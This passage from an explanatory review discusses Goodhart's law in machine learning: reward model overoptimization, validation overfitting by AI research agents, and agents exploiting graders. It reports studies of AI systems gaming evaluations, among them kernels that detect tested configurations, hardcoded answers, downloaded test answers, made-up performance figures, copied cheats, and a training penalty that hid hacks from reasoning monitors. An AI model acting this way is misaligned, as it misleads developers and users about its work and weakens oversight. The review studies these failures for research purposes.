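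Even when a proxy correlates highly with the goal, how strictly one can safely select on it depends on how heavy-tailed the errors are. At a correlation of 0.99, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors is to select no more strictly than the top 14%, while their approximate formula for normal errors gives a limit of about one candidate in 50 billion. They also construct a case in which performance on the goal becomes infinitely bad, because the worst candidates have the heaviest-tailed errors.

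*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) applies the idea to training with a KL penalty. Suppose a policy changes so that one answer in a hundred has an error above 1,000 points and the rest stay as they were. Its average reward rises by about 10 points or more, with no improvement in quality. If the chance of an error above *t* was originally 1/*t*³, the KL divergence from the original policy is only about 0.15 nats. If the errors were normal with a standard deviation of one, it would be about 5,000 nats. A KL penalty therefore prevents this change when errors are thin-tailed but barely discourages it when they are heavy-tailed.

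Kwa and colleagues prove that when the learned reward has heavy-tailed errors, some policies get arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting model, yet are no more useful than it. If the errors are thin-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, loosening the KL penalty keeps increasing true quality.

The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked thin-tailed, one when scoring random strings of tokens and the other when scoring text written by a language model. This seems to conflict with the decline that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality, though OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails. In their simple example of such dependence, quality follows a normal distribution, and the proxy is exact for very good and very bad answers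 but noisy for middling ones. The proxy is unbiased and no error has a heavy tail. Yet nearly all the highest scores belong to middling answers whose errors happened to raise their scores, so strict selection returns average quality to its level before selection.

Majka and El-Mhamdi make the same point more generally in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), which drops the assumption of independence. Thin tails don't guarantee safety, because in one of the paper's cases large errors tend to occur where the goal is low, and a thinner tail makes the goal fall faster.

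These results help explain the benchmark record. The sampling error in a score on 10,000 test images is bounded, close to normal and mostly unrelated to how good the model is, so the favorable theorem roughly applies. A reward model may meet the condition on tails, but its errors depend on features of the answers, such as length or a confident tone. Training can push a model toward those features, but it can't target the sampling error in a test set the model hasn't seen.

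### Adversarial examples

Image classifiers are an older example of systems that test well but fail under stronger optimization. Since 2013, researchers have shown that tiny changes to a picture, often too small for a person to notice, can make an accurate classifier give the wrong answer. They usually find these changes by following the gradient of the classifier's output, which shows which pixel changes affect it most. New photographs almost never contain such patterns, so a classifier can do well on a fresh test set and still fail on pictures altered this way. Gao and colleagues describe this field of research as very closely related to reward model overoptimization.

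Researchers have developed ways to make networks more robust, but reward models still had this weakness in March 2026. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) covers process reward models, which score each step of an argument. Gradient-based search raised the scores these models gave to invalid reasoning. Policies trained against them reached near-perfect reward scores while their accuracy stagnated, and part of the gain in reward came from changes in style.

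An attacker who edits a grader's input directly has an advantage over a policy, which has to learn to write the exploit. In a gradient-guided search by Kwa and colleagues, the best sequence scored only about two points above average. It was also so improbable that a policy writing it 1% of the time would have had a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the original model. Adversarial examples show that a grader has exploitable errors, but a policy trained against it will not necessarily find all of them.

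### Stopping early and improving the grader

Those who think the benign results transfer can reply that developers know about overoptimization and have ways to limit it. The easiest is to stop training early. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, a KL penalty had the same effect on gold reward as ending training sooner, and stopping when gold reward peaks keeps all the gains.

Maier and colleagues object that nobody can locate the peak in advance. The scaling laws partly answer this objection. Gao and colleagues could predict peak gold rewards for reward models of different sizes, but only after measuring gold reward in similar runs. A limit on KL divergence cannot replace such measurements. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model whose accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45 of a 476-step training run, while the logged KL divergence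 was still below 0.01. Measuring held-out accuracy during training would have revealed the problem at once.

Another remedy is to collect fresh comparisons on the current policy's answers and retrain the reward model. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a reinforcement learning run into *k* such rounds adds *bd* ln *k* to the final gold reward. Each doubling of *k* adds the same amount, so each extra round adds less than the one before. Wang and colleagues' 2026 survey of reward hacking also reports diminishing gains from repeated retraining.

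Developers can instead check a sample of answers against a better standard during training. Wang, Du and colleagues replaced the proxy with the gold reward for a random 20% of answers and added a mild penalty for inflated scores. Judges then preferred the trained model to the starting one 71% of the time, compared with 67% without checks. Checking 2% of answers with a penalty ten times as large had almost no benefit. Two popular fixes, penalizing length and taking the lower of two reward models' scores, reduced that preference rate to 60% and 61% respectively.

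Predicting whether a fix will work could avoid an unnecessary full training run. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, changed how much a reward model favored features such as headings and lists, then predicted the effect on the policy from samples of its current answers. They excluded two of the eight edited reward models because many answers reached the length limit. For the other six, all 20 consistent predictions were correct about the direction of the change.

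Predicting which edits would best reduce unearned reward was harder. The forecast ranking was nearly right over the first 30 steps. By step 200, the order had reversed for the artificial edits, but the forecast ranking held for three real upgrades of the reward model. Developers could therefore choose the wrong fix after a short trial, which weakens the case for relying on quick iteration.

OpenAI has described a mild failure in ChatGPT, which began to mention goblins and gremlins for no good reason. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that use of "goblin" rose 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. A reward signal for the optional "Nerdy" personality had accidentally favored creature metaphors. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but two thirds of the goblin mentions, and later training spread the habit to other modes.

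According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company removed the reward signal and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so the habit increased again in that model. The case fits the defenders' picture of a harmless, visible and fixable error, but it also shows that a flaw can outlast the reward that caused it. Other flaws, such as false statements about the law, are much harder to spot than goblins.

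### Obvious junk and fluent errors

Some people accept that overoptimization happens but doubt that it is dangerous. They argue that a language model trained hard against a reward model ends up producing nonsense, such as one word over and over. Nobody would deploy such a model, they say, and it has not become any better at causing harm.

This is plausible when nothing keeps the model close to ordinary text, but developers use KL penalties partly to prevent such output. A model trained with these penalties can still make errors that read well. The policies in Wang, Du and colleagues' experiment wrote fluent descriptions of towns that do not exist. Over its full training run, the model in *Better Call Reward* used more citations and more legal language, while 141 of 320 held-out answers went from right to wrong and only 4 went from wrong to right. A user without legal training could easily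 have thought the later answers were better.

None of these models pursued a harmful plan, so the experiments do not demonstrate the competent kind of failure that worries critics most. They do show that a developer who tracks only overall success can miss a growing problem. *CriticHack* (2026) studied robots trained on rewards from models that interpret images. The robots' success rate rose during training, while a specific failure to follow the meaning of the task became more common.

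## What happens when AI agents take over the researchers' search

Training against a reward model differs from benchmark research in several ways. Having an AI agent take over the researchers' routine changes much less, though the agent can repeat the routine hundreds of times in a row without supervision. If the benign results transfer to any stronger kind of optimization, they should transfer to this one.

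### An agent that sees only its scores

Bertran and colleagues had Claude Opus, a language model from Anthropic, carry out the routine on eight tasks: predicting income from census records, classifying synthetic gene data, judging the sentiment of sentences, classifying CIFAR-10 images, classifying ImageNet images, generating images, modeling text, and training a reward model on human preferences.

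The agent, which the researchers call the explorer, sees only each model's score on a validation set that it cannot open. On most tasks this set has between 5,000 and 50,000 examples. The researchers told the explorer to try a range of approaches and use the metric to choose among them. They also kept a holdout set away from every agent and used it to score each new best model after the run.

Some runs lasted several hundred rounds. On all eight tasks, the validation and holdout scores stayed close throughout, so the sampling gap remained small.

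Arora and Zhang had attributed the small gaps in human research to successful models having short recipes. Bertran and colleagues could test this directly, because a fresh copy of an AI model retains nothing from an earlier run. Whenever the explorer reached a new best score, a second agent read its notes and code and condensed the strategy into a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens. A third agent, the reproducer, built a model from that prompt and the training data. It had no access to the validation set or the explorer's code and notes, so information the explorer had learned from the validation set could reach the new model only through the prompt. One 64-token prompt, for the sentiment task, specifies a small pretrained language model, a learning rate, a batch size and a few other settings.

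With 32-token prompts, the reproducer matched the explorer at 38 of 41 checkpoints, missing two on ImageNet and one on CIFAR-10. Doubling the prompt length did not increase the number of matches. With an empty prompt, the reproducer did only about as well as the explorer had in its first round, so the prompts carried useful information. In a separate test on the text-modeling task, performance held up at 16 tokens but dropped sharply at 8.

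The test for a match was lenient, however. A reproducer passed if its validation score was at most 5% worse than the explorer's in relative terms. For a CIFAR-10 model with 94% accuracy, that allows a loss of 4.7 points, far more than the inflation that Fregonara and colleagues measured on the same benchmark. The formal guarantee is even looser. With a 100,000-token vocabulary, a 32-token prompt can carry about 530 bits, so with 5,000 examples the guarantee allows an error of about 20 points. It also covers only the reproducer's model. The explorer's holdout scores are therefore the best evidence that it did not overfit, and the short prompts help explain why.

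### One bit per attempt

In a second experiment, the explorer no longer saw scores and learned only whether each model had beaten the previous best, a stricter version of Blum and Hardt's Ladder. It did as well as before or slightly better on the holdout sets for all eight tasks. Bertran and colleagues think this is because the agent often chooses between quite different strategies, and the differences are large enough to show up in a yes-or-no answer.

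This experiment provides a much tighter guarantee, and it covers the explorer's own models. The researchers allowed at most 50 submissions and seven improvements. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so a run with seven improvements has about 14 million possible sequences of answers, and identifying one takes about 24 bits. The resulting 95% confidence intervals for the five classification tasks range from ±0.6 to ±2.5 points. The measured differences between validation and holdout accuracy were 0.0 to 1.9 points, all within the intervals.

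Blum and Hardt suggested that human researchers follow a similar rule by habit. An agent can evidently follow such a rule without doing worse.

### When the agent could open the validation set

Bertran and colleagues then tried to make the same agents overfit. They put the validation examples and their labels in the explorer's workspace. They told the explorer that its sole objective was to maximize the validation score, and that past agents had achieved very strong results. They also shrank the validation set for five of the tasks, cutting CIFAR-10's from 5,000 images to 200, and added wrong labels for two of those five.

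This time the explorers overfit at 38 of 102 checkpoints, where the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. They had trained on the validation examples, either by mixing them into the training data or by fine-tuning on them afterwards. These gains disappeared when a reproducer worked from a 128-token prompt without the validation set. Reproduction failed at all 38 overfit checkpoints and at only 6 of the other 64, so it could be a practical check for this kind of overfitting.

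The experiment does not separate the effect of access from the effect of the instructions, because the researchers changed both on every task. Every exploit the agents used required direct access to the examples. But Bertran and colleagues did not test agents with access and neutral instructions, which might have left the validation set alone. They also did not test agents with aggressive instructions and no access, which might have found some way to exploit the scores, such as the boosting attack.

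### Programs that check which case they are running

Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, found frequent failures without any instruction to cheat and after far fewer rounds. Three language models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) were asked to speed up kernels, which are small programs that run on a graphics chip. The 22 kinds of kernel were for scientific simulation and cryptography.

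In each round, the model rewrites the best program so far. The test system runs the new version on three configurations, which are combinations of settings such as problem size, and reports its speed and correctness on each. The new version replaces the old one if its combined score is higher. After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego measured the final program on one configuration that the search had not used.

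In 53 runs, the final program was at least 5% faster than the original on the measured configurations. In 16 of these (30%), it either gave wrong results on the held-out configuration or was less than 5% faster there. The table gives examples, with speeds relative to the original program.

| Task and model | Measured cases | Held-out case | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step in a cryptographic proof (Opus 4.7) | 8.1× | 0.90× | Fast code only for polynomials of degree 2 |
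| 3D Fourier transform (GPT-5.5) | 2.95× | 0.23× | Fast code only for certain sizes |
| Binary-field multiplication (Opus 4.7) | 2.1× | 0.34× | Subroutine too heavy for a more complex calculation |
| Cryptographic table lookup (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 36.5× | Wrong results | Wrong constant in code that never ran during the search |
| Adding points on a curve (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 6.9× | 1.02× | Method suited only to evenly spread data |
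| Number-theoretic transform (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 1.4× | 1.01× | Hardware already at its limit |

A kernel has to read its settings to run, so it can also check which case it is in. The first program in the table tests whether the degree is 2, as it was in all the measured configurations. If so, the program takes a fast route, and otherwise it takes a slow, unoptimized one. Gallego calls this fingerprinting. The task description prohibited hard-coding such values, and Opus 4.7 obeyed the wording by having the program read the degree while running and branch on it.

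Gallego attributes nine of the failures to fingerprinting, defined broadly enough to include the binary-field program, which never checks its settings. Opus 4.7 had rewritten a subroutine that the measured calculation uses three times per thread and the held-out one uses fifteen times. With fifteen uses, the program ran out of fast memory. The held-out calculation never appeared in the model's ten rounds of reasoning. The search had rewarded speed on the measured calculation without penalizing the loss on the held-out one.

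Two more programs gave wrong results in cases the search had never run. Three used methods that suited only the measured sizes or data.

### How bad the failures were

Gallego counts the remaining two failures as harmless. In one, a wave simulation, the original program already reached 97% of the chip's maximum speed on the held-out configuration, so the new program, though a real improvement, could not run much faster there. Without these two cases, the failure rate is 14 in 53, or 26%.

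Many of the other failures were also mild. Programmers routinely write fast code for common cases. Six of the nine fingerprinting programs were only 5% to 12% slower than the original on the held-out configuration, so their users would mostly miss out on a promised improvement. The two programs that gave wrong results are more worrying, because anybody who trusted the measured score would have deployed them.

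In another respect, 30% is too low. The descriptions of three tasks accidentally revealed the held-out configuration, and four winning programs contained special code for it. All four passed the final test, so Gallego counted them as successes. He then reran these tasks with and without the disclosure. Removing it eliminated the special code that depended on it, though GPT-5.5 still covered one held-out case by guessing a standard size. The number of passes hardly changed, with seven of nine passing with the disclosure and eight of nine without it. In one case, however, GPT-5.5's program ran at 2.31 times the original speed on the held-out configuration with the disclosure and only 0.68 times without it.

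The exact rates are uncertain because Gallego used one type of chip and mostly ran each combination of task and model once. When he repeated three of the runs, one again produced a program that lost speed on the held-out configuration, but for a different reason. Another no longer produced an improvement, and the third succeeded both times. Classifying the failures also depends partly on judgment. A language model assigned the categories, and a second model that did not see the first one's labels agreed in 15 of 21 cases.

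Whether these failures are sampling gaps depends on what counts as a fresh example of the same kind. If the program is meant to work on every configuration, Gallego's test set has only three items, and the sampling gap is large. If only those three configurations matter, new input data would give nearly the same speeds, and there is hardly any gap. Bertran and colleagues split their validation and holdout sets at random from one source, while Gallego deliberately chose held-out configurations that differed from the measured ones. This makes his test stricter and accounts for part of the contrast between the two studies.

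Gallego also proves that fingerprinting by exact values stops paying when the possible values are too many to guess. Suppose that evaluators draw *N* configurations at random, that no single value has a probability above *μ*, and that a program has special code for *L* values, each of which can shift its score by up to *σ*. The expected inflation is then at most

2*σL*√(*μ*/*N*).

Cryptographic standards use only a handful of moduli, so a program can include special code for each one. If evaluators instead draw a problem size from 100,000 possibilities, special code for 128 of them gains almost nothing. The theorem does not apply to programs that check for a range of values, or to methods that happen to suit the test data.

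### Overfitting or noise in Kaggle competitions

MLE-bench tests agents on past Kaggle competitions, where they can win medals by matching the top human contestants. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) ran several kinds of search on 22 of these competitions, with 24 hours for each attempt. The agents could not see test scores. They judged each candidate solution by cross-validation, which means training on four fifths of the available data, scoring on the remaining fifth, and repeating until every fifth has been used for scoring once.

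Choosing the final candidate by its test score instead of its validation score would have raised the share of attempts that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. Toledo and colleagues describe this as systematic overfitting, but the comparison alone can't establish that. Choosing by test score also benefits from luck in the test set, and noise in the validation score can lead to the wrong choice even without overfitting.

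A partly overlapping team later concluded in *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) that noise was the main cause. They first reproduced the problem on 30 competitions. When agents reported their own scores from changing splits of the data, they beat about 57% of human entries on average after 24 hours and had not improved by 72 hours. The researchers then kept the splits constant, hid the labels, ran the scoring outside the agent's control and reserved a separate set of data for the final choice. With these changes, agents beat an average of 72% of human entries after 24 hours and 76% after 72 hours.

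Choosing the final candidate on a fresh set made little difference, though it should have helped considerably if the agents had been overfitting to the set that guided the search. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that lucky splits and faulty scores had misled the earlier searches. This is a convincing argument against memorization of the search set. But they changed several things together, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from reducing noise and how much from preventing agents from inflating their own scores. They also warn that real overfitting may appear with more computing power.

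The same system did exploit test data on another benchmark, AIRS-Bench, which has 20 tasks from recent research. It beat the published record on 11 of them, but an audit of its code raised concerns about five. On a set of questions about financial reports, it downloaded the original dataset and looked up the test answers, which gave it a perfect score when the previous record was 0.78. On another task, it trained on the examples that the benchmark used as its test set. The other three cases were milder and involved pretrained models that may have seen the test problems or had already learned a very similar task.

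The experiment hid the labels, but the agent used a public copy available online, although nobody had told it to cheat. This partly addresses a gap in Bertran and colleagues' stress test, because it shows that an agent with access to the answers may use them without aggressive instructions.

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of agents that could see only validation results. It ran six agents on 18 research tasks, three times each, for 100 rounds per run, then scored the model with the best validation result once on a hidden test set. On a scale where 1 is the full range of the metric, the agents' average test improvements were between 0.13 and 0.19, and the average difference between validation and test improvement was between 0.025 and 0.045. This difference counts deviations in both directions, so it includes luck as well as overfitting. Runs with larger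 improvements did not have significantly larger differences.

### Two coding agents with the same instructions

*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on a problem from a real product. A program had to identify the verses in an error-prone transcript of a Quran recitation and divide the transcript between them. Each agent had three runs, each limited to 30 experiments or one hour. The score measured errors, with 2 for an empty program and about 0 for a perfect one.

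The first study scored the agents on the same 258 recordings they were working on, and the error report gave the right answer for every miss. Codex reached an average error of 0.007 and Claude 0.078. Both found much the same general method, and Codex was only modestly ahead after 13 experiments. Claude then stopped, while Codex went on to write special rules for individual recordings. Codex's final programs contained 19, 39 and 41 specific verse numbers, and one program matched a single garbled transcript directly to its answer. Claude's programs contained none, and it had explicitly declined to write rules for single recordings.

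For the second study, the researchers set aside 107 recordings for a hidden test, removed the answers from the error reports, told both agents about the test and isolated the runs from one another. The agents no longer hardcoded verse numbers. Because the researchers made all four changes at once, it is unclear which mattered most. Askarbekuly and colleagues suspect that making memorization useless mattered more than telling the agents about the test.

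Codex's programs still fitted the visible recordings more closely than the hidden ones, and in two runs their error was about ten times as high on the hidden recordings. But when identifying and dividing verses in the hidden recordings, they had an average error of 0.085, compared with 0.121 for Claude's programs. The extra optimization had inflated Codex's score on the visible recordings without making its programs worse. Claude still came out ahead on the overall score because one Codex program failed to reject a recording that was not a recitation, and the hidden test contained only two such recordings.

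### A position between the two sides

These studies suggest that the benign results transfer in some cases but not others. The number of attempts matters less than how much the optimizer can learn about the particular test and whether its solutions can behave differently in the tested cases than elsewhere.

| Study | Length of search | What the agent could learn about the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
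| Bertran and colleagues, closed validation set | Up to several hundred rounds | One score per model | Small gaps |
| Bertran and colleagues, open validation set | At least 15 rounds | Every example and label | 38 of 102 checkpoints overfit |
| Gallego | 10 to 15 rounds | Results for each of three cases | 14 of 53 improvements failed to carry over, plus 2 harmless cases |
| Hambardzumyan and colleagues, hidden scoring | 72 hours | One score per program | Test results kept improving |
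| Zou and colleagues | 100 rounds | Validation results only | Small gaps |
| Askarbekuly and colleagues, first study | 12 to 30 experiments | The right answer after each miss | One of the two agents hardcoded answers |

The number of attempts does not predict the results in this table. Some of the longest searches had small gaps, and some of the shortest had serious failures. Attempts matter mainly because of the information they reveal. In the yes-or-no experiment by Bertran and colleagues, a run with seven improvements could reveal about 24 bits of information about thousands of examples. Gallego calculates that his test system could return up to 1,920 bits about only three configurations in ten rounds. To guarantee that no score was inflated by more than a tenth of the possible range, he would have needed about 530 configurations with yes-or-no feedback, and about 67,000 with the detailed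 feedback he used.

Whether a program can treat tested cases differently also helps explain the results. An image classifier could in principle memorize the validation pictures, but an explorer that has never seen them cannot train it to do so. A kernel receives its settings every time it runs, so it can identify the tested ones, and a program that divides transcripts can recognize one its author has already seen.

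But a program's ability to read its settings is neither sufficient nor necessary for failure. All of Gallego's programs had this ability, yet 37 of the 53 improvements carried over to the held-out configuration. The binary-field program and the three programs with badly suited methods failed without checking anything. The small, unrepresentative set of measured cases better explains these failures.

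Overfitting also depends on the agent's own behavior. The two coding agents, Claude and Codex, had the same information and the same opportunity to use it, but only Codex wrote answers into its programs. It did so mostly in the later experiments, so additional attempts can lead to overfitting once there is something specific to learn. The position therefore predicts when overfitting is possible better than it predicts whether a given agent will overfit.

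Each side of the dispute about transfer is right under different conditions. Defenders picture an agent as a faster research community, and this fits well when the agent gets only overall scores from a large hidden test set. Critics expect agents to find ways of scoring that researchers would not have used, which fits better when the test is small or the agent can get at the answers. Developers can often choose to give the agent only overall scores from a large hidden test set, but they may overlook another source of information. In Askarbekuly and colleagues' second study, a Codex run found another agent's unfinished solution in a shared version-control database, and the researchers had to discard the run.

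The position also concerns only what an optimizer learns about a particular set of test cases. Hambardzumyan and colleagues observed bugs in evaluation code that produced perfect validation scores on any split of the data, after which the search made no further progress. Such a bug creates a proxy gap that hiding the test examples does not close.

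## When an agent exploits the grader instead of overfitting the sample

A system that passes because of a flaw in the grader scores just as well on new examples, as the coin-flip test with a buggy grading program illustrated. The same can happen when an agent writes programs and a test suite grades them.

### Why fresh tasks do not reveal the problem

Suppose a company trains several agents to write programs that remove duplicate entries from customer databases, using the same 1,000 tasks for each agent. For each task, a test suite runs the agent's program on sample files and checks that no duplicates remain. The suite doesn't check that every customer is still in the file, so a program that deletes nearly everything also passes.

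| Agent | Training tasks | Fresh tasks, same tests | Fresh tasks, tests that also look for missing customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: solves 80% of tasks and fails the rest | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Memorizing: knows the training solutions and solves 60% of other tasks | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| Deleting: solves 60% of tasks and deletes the data in the rest | 100% | 100% | 60% |

On fresh tasks, the memorizing agent's score falls by 40 points, which is a sampling gap. The deleting agent's score is also 40 points too high, but this is a proxy gap, so it remains on fresh tasks. Comparing ranks doesn't help either. With the original tests, the deleting agent ranks first on fresh tasks, although the honest agent does the job best.

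The replication that cleared ImageNet of overfitting can't reliably detect this failure either, because a systematic error in the original labeling procedure would probably recur in the new labels. ImageNet was still fairly safe from it because an image classifier can only name a class. An agent that runs commands and edits files can often change the labels or the scoring program.

The result of a retest also depends on whether people retest the program or the agent. Suppose an agent writes the expected answers to the visible tests into its program, as Codex did with the Quran recordings. Running the finished program on new inputs reveals the program's sampling gap. Giving the agent a new task with new visible tests may not reveal the agent's proxy gap, because the agent can write the new answers into its next program.

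*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes real cases from systems that rewrite their own prompts. In one, a language model judged code quality on a scale of 1 to 5, and an optimizer, also a language model, rewrote the judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to reference ratings. One rewrite deleted the scoring guide. The judge then returned no usable ratings, so the scoring program filled in a default of 3 every time. A constant 3 happened to be closer to the reference ratings than the judge's scattered 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system kept the useless instructions. A test on fresh code with similar reference ratings would also have shown an improvement.

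In another of Wahi's cases, agents found answer keys stored in their working environment. They passed 100% of the tests, although their true success rate was 68%.

### Comparing models with different training

Experiments can measure how often agents exploit the grader and whether stronger optimization makes them do it more. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from 2025 or earlier on multi-step programming work, such as cleaning data, searching logs for the cause of a fault and speeding up a program. Each agent could run commands and edit files. A program that the agent could not access recomputed the right answers, and a separate rule-based check searched the log of the agent's actions for exploits.

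A run can therefore count as both correct and exploitative. In one run, OpenAI's o3 found a file of ready-made answers that the task description did not mention, and copied them. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero submitted made-up performance figures and an empty file in place of a trained model. The submission passed the ordinary checks and failed only the hidden recomputation.

Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for R1-Zero. A model's success rate did not predict its exploit rate. Both o3 and Opus 4.5 succeeded on about 88% of tasks, but o3 used an exploit in 11.8% of cases and Opus 4.5 in none.

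The comparison most relevant to optimization pressure is between R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3, which have the same architecture and pretraining. V3's later training relied mainly on imitating good example answers, while R1-Zero went straight from text prediction to reinforcement learning. V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6%, and R1-Zero's was higher, as critics of transfer would expect. But R1-Zero may exploit more because it had more reinforcement learning or because it never had V3's training on good examples. The comparison can't separate these explanations, so Thaman calls it observational.

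Comparisons within other companies have the same weakness. OpenAI's exploit rates rise from 0.9% for GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model, to between 6.8% and 11.8% for its reasoning models, which had much more reinforcement learning. Anthropic's rates fall from 3.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 0% for the later Sonnet 4.5. Thaman counts this as support too, because 3.7 Sonnet leans more toward reasoning. But the drop fits at least as well with the view that developers can train models not to exploit the grader, since Sonnet 4.5 was also trained with reinforcement learning.

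The smallest rates are less precise than they look. Each model attempted 10 instances of each of the four kinds of task, with six steps per instance. Even if every step counts separately, a single exploit would be 1.7% of the steps in one kind of task, yet the paper gives V3 rates of 0.4% to 0.8%. This imprecision is far too small to explain the difference between V3 and R1-Zero.

Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks, with more data, misleading extra files and tighter limits on time and memory. The available exploits stayed the same. Solving a task without an exploit typically took 23 tool calls instead of 12, and the exploit rate rose for all 13 models.

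| Model | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The increases for the two Claude models are too small to be significant on their own, but the overall pattern is clear. The models had no further training between the two versions, so more training did not cause the increase. Thaman attributes it to agents turning to an exploit when it is simpler than the honest solution. If so, a low exploit rate on easy tasks is weak evidence about the rate on hard ones.

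Exploit rates also rose when Thaman linked tasks into chains, with a sharp jump at five steps. The fifth step is the first that the agent cannot check for itself, which may make honest work less attractive. Longer chains also give agents more chances to cheat, and each chain counts only once, so the rate would rise somewhat even if agents behaved the same way at every step.

### Following one model through training

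A better way to study optimization pressure is to train a model on a flawed reward and measure it before and after. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) did this in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* with gridworlds, small puzzles in which an agent moves around a grid. Each puzzle has a visible reward, used in training, and a hidden score for what the designers wanted. The researchers trained four Qwen models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Before training, all four did badly on both measures and showed no reward-hacking gap between the two, so any such gap afterwards came from the training.

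In a puzzle called Boat Race, the agent earns visible reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, and the hidden score measures progress around the track. The trained models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. For the two largest models, visible reward reached about 22 while the hidden score ended near 0, compared with about 50 for completing laps.

Çağatan and Zhao attribute the exploit to poor exploration, saying the models find a quick source of reward, settle on it and never try the intended route. Neither more detailed feedback on individual steps nor a longer memory of past moves helped. On another puzzle, prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed the exploit. Rewarding random variation either had no effect or made the models incoherent.

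The study's figures suggest a simpler cause in Boat Race. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps without training on the puzzle and got a hidden score of 48, but its visible reward was only 24. The paper estimates the maximum visible reward at about 50, yet near-perfect racing earned barely more than going back and forth. Even a model that had tried the intended route would therefore have had little reason to prefer it.

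The other puzzle with a flawed reward, Absent Supervisor, has a shortcut through a forbidden area. The visible reward includes a penalty for using it only when a supervisor is present. The 14-billion-parameter model ended with a visible reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. In two of three runs, the 7-billion-parameter model reached about 25 and 10. (Çağatan and Zhao stopped the 14-billion runs on both puzzles early because of their cost.)

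On this puzzle, training the larger models opened a gap of about 15 points while improving the hidden score. This result is milder than the paper's general summary, in which hidden performance fails to improve, and milder than the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured with learned reward models. The visible reward was already near its maximum of about 40, so further training could not have widened the gap much.

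Another limitation is that the prompts never explained the goal or the rules, so a model that takes a shortcut may not know that the designers object to it. When an untrained Qwen3-235B-Instruct was told to complete laps in Boat Race, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22. Confusion can also make a model look better than it is. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got an excellent hidden score for letting itself be switched off, but it had mistaken the off-switch for an item to collect.

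Training on programming tasks instead of in a toy setting gives a similar result. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* uses open models and tools to repeat an experiment in which models that learned to exploit coding tests also began to misbehave in unrelated ways. Reward hacking appeared consistently during training across a range of models and settings. The wider misbehavior was severe in some evaluations and absent or rare in others. Models trained with a KL penalty still learned to exploit the tests, but their written reasoning described genuine attempts to solve the problem.

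### A penalty that made exploits harder to see

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating, usually with the help of another model. This gives them evidence besides the score, as long as training does not also optimize the reasoning.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with reward hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning over the course of training, while signs of reward hacking in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

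If the number of hacks is proportional to the signs of hacking in the solutions, hacks that the reasoning didn't mention roughly quadrupled (0.364 × 1.26 / 0.112 ≈ 4.1). Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that hacking was decreasing.

In a comparable run in which the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model kept discussing hacks about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change in wording, but it doesn't show whether the penalty also caused the 26% increase in hacking. Google analyzed a small run that was not part of any production model, so the percentages may be quite different elsewhere.

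### Changing what an agent sees

An agent's tendency to exploit a grader can also change greatly without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, all released models with fixed parameters. The agents worked on programming problems in which one visible test had a wrong expected answer, so every correct program failed. The instructions prohibited special treatment of test inputs, so an agent could pass only by breaking that rule. They also told agents to stop and report any task they could not complete as specified.

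When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared record of one another's programs, each marked accepted if it passed the tests and rejected if it failed. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheating program accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Approval explains part of this. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated when told that code which passes the visible tests counts as accepted, compared with 4 of 68 when not told this. When the record showed an accepted cheat followed by a line saying that an audit had reversed the decision, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Most agents still copied the cheat, so the example itself also matters, perhaps because it shows a method that works.

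In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each program and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that later saw the rejected code cheated. Catching an exploit does not keep it from spreading if other agents can still read the code.

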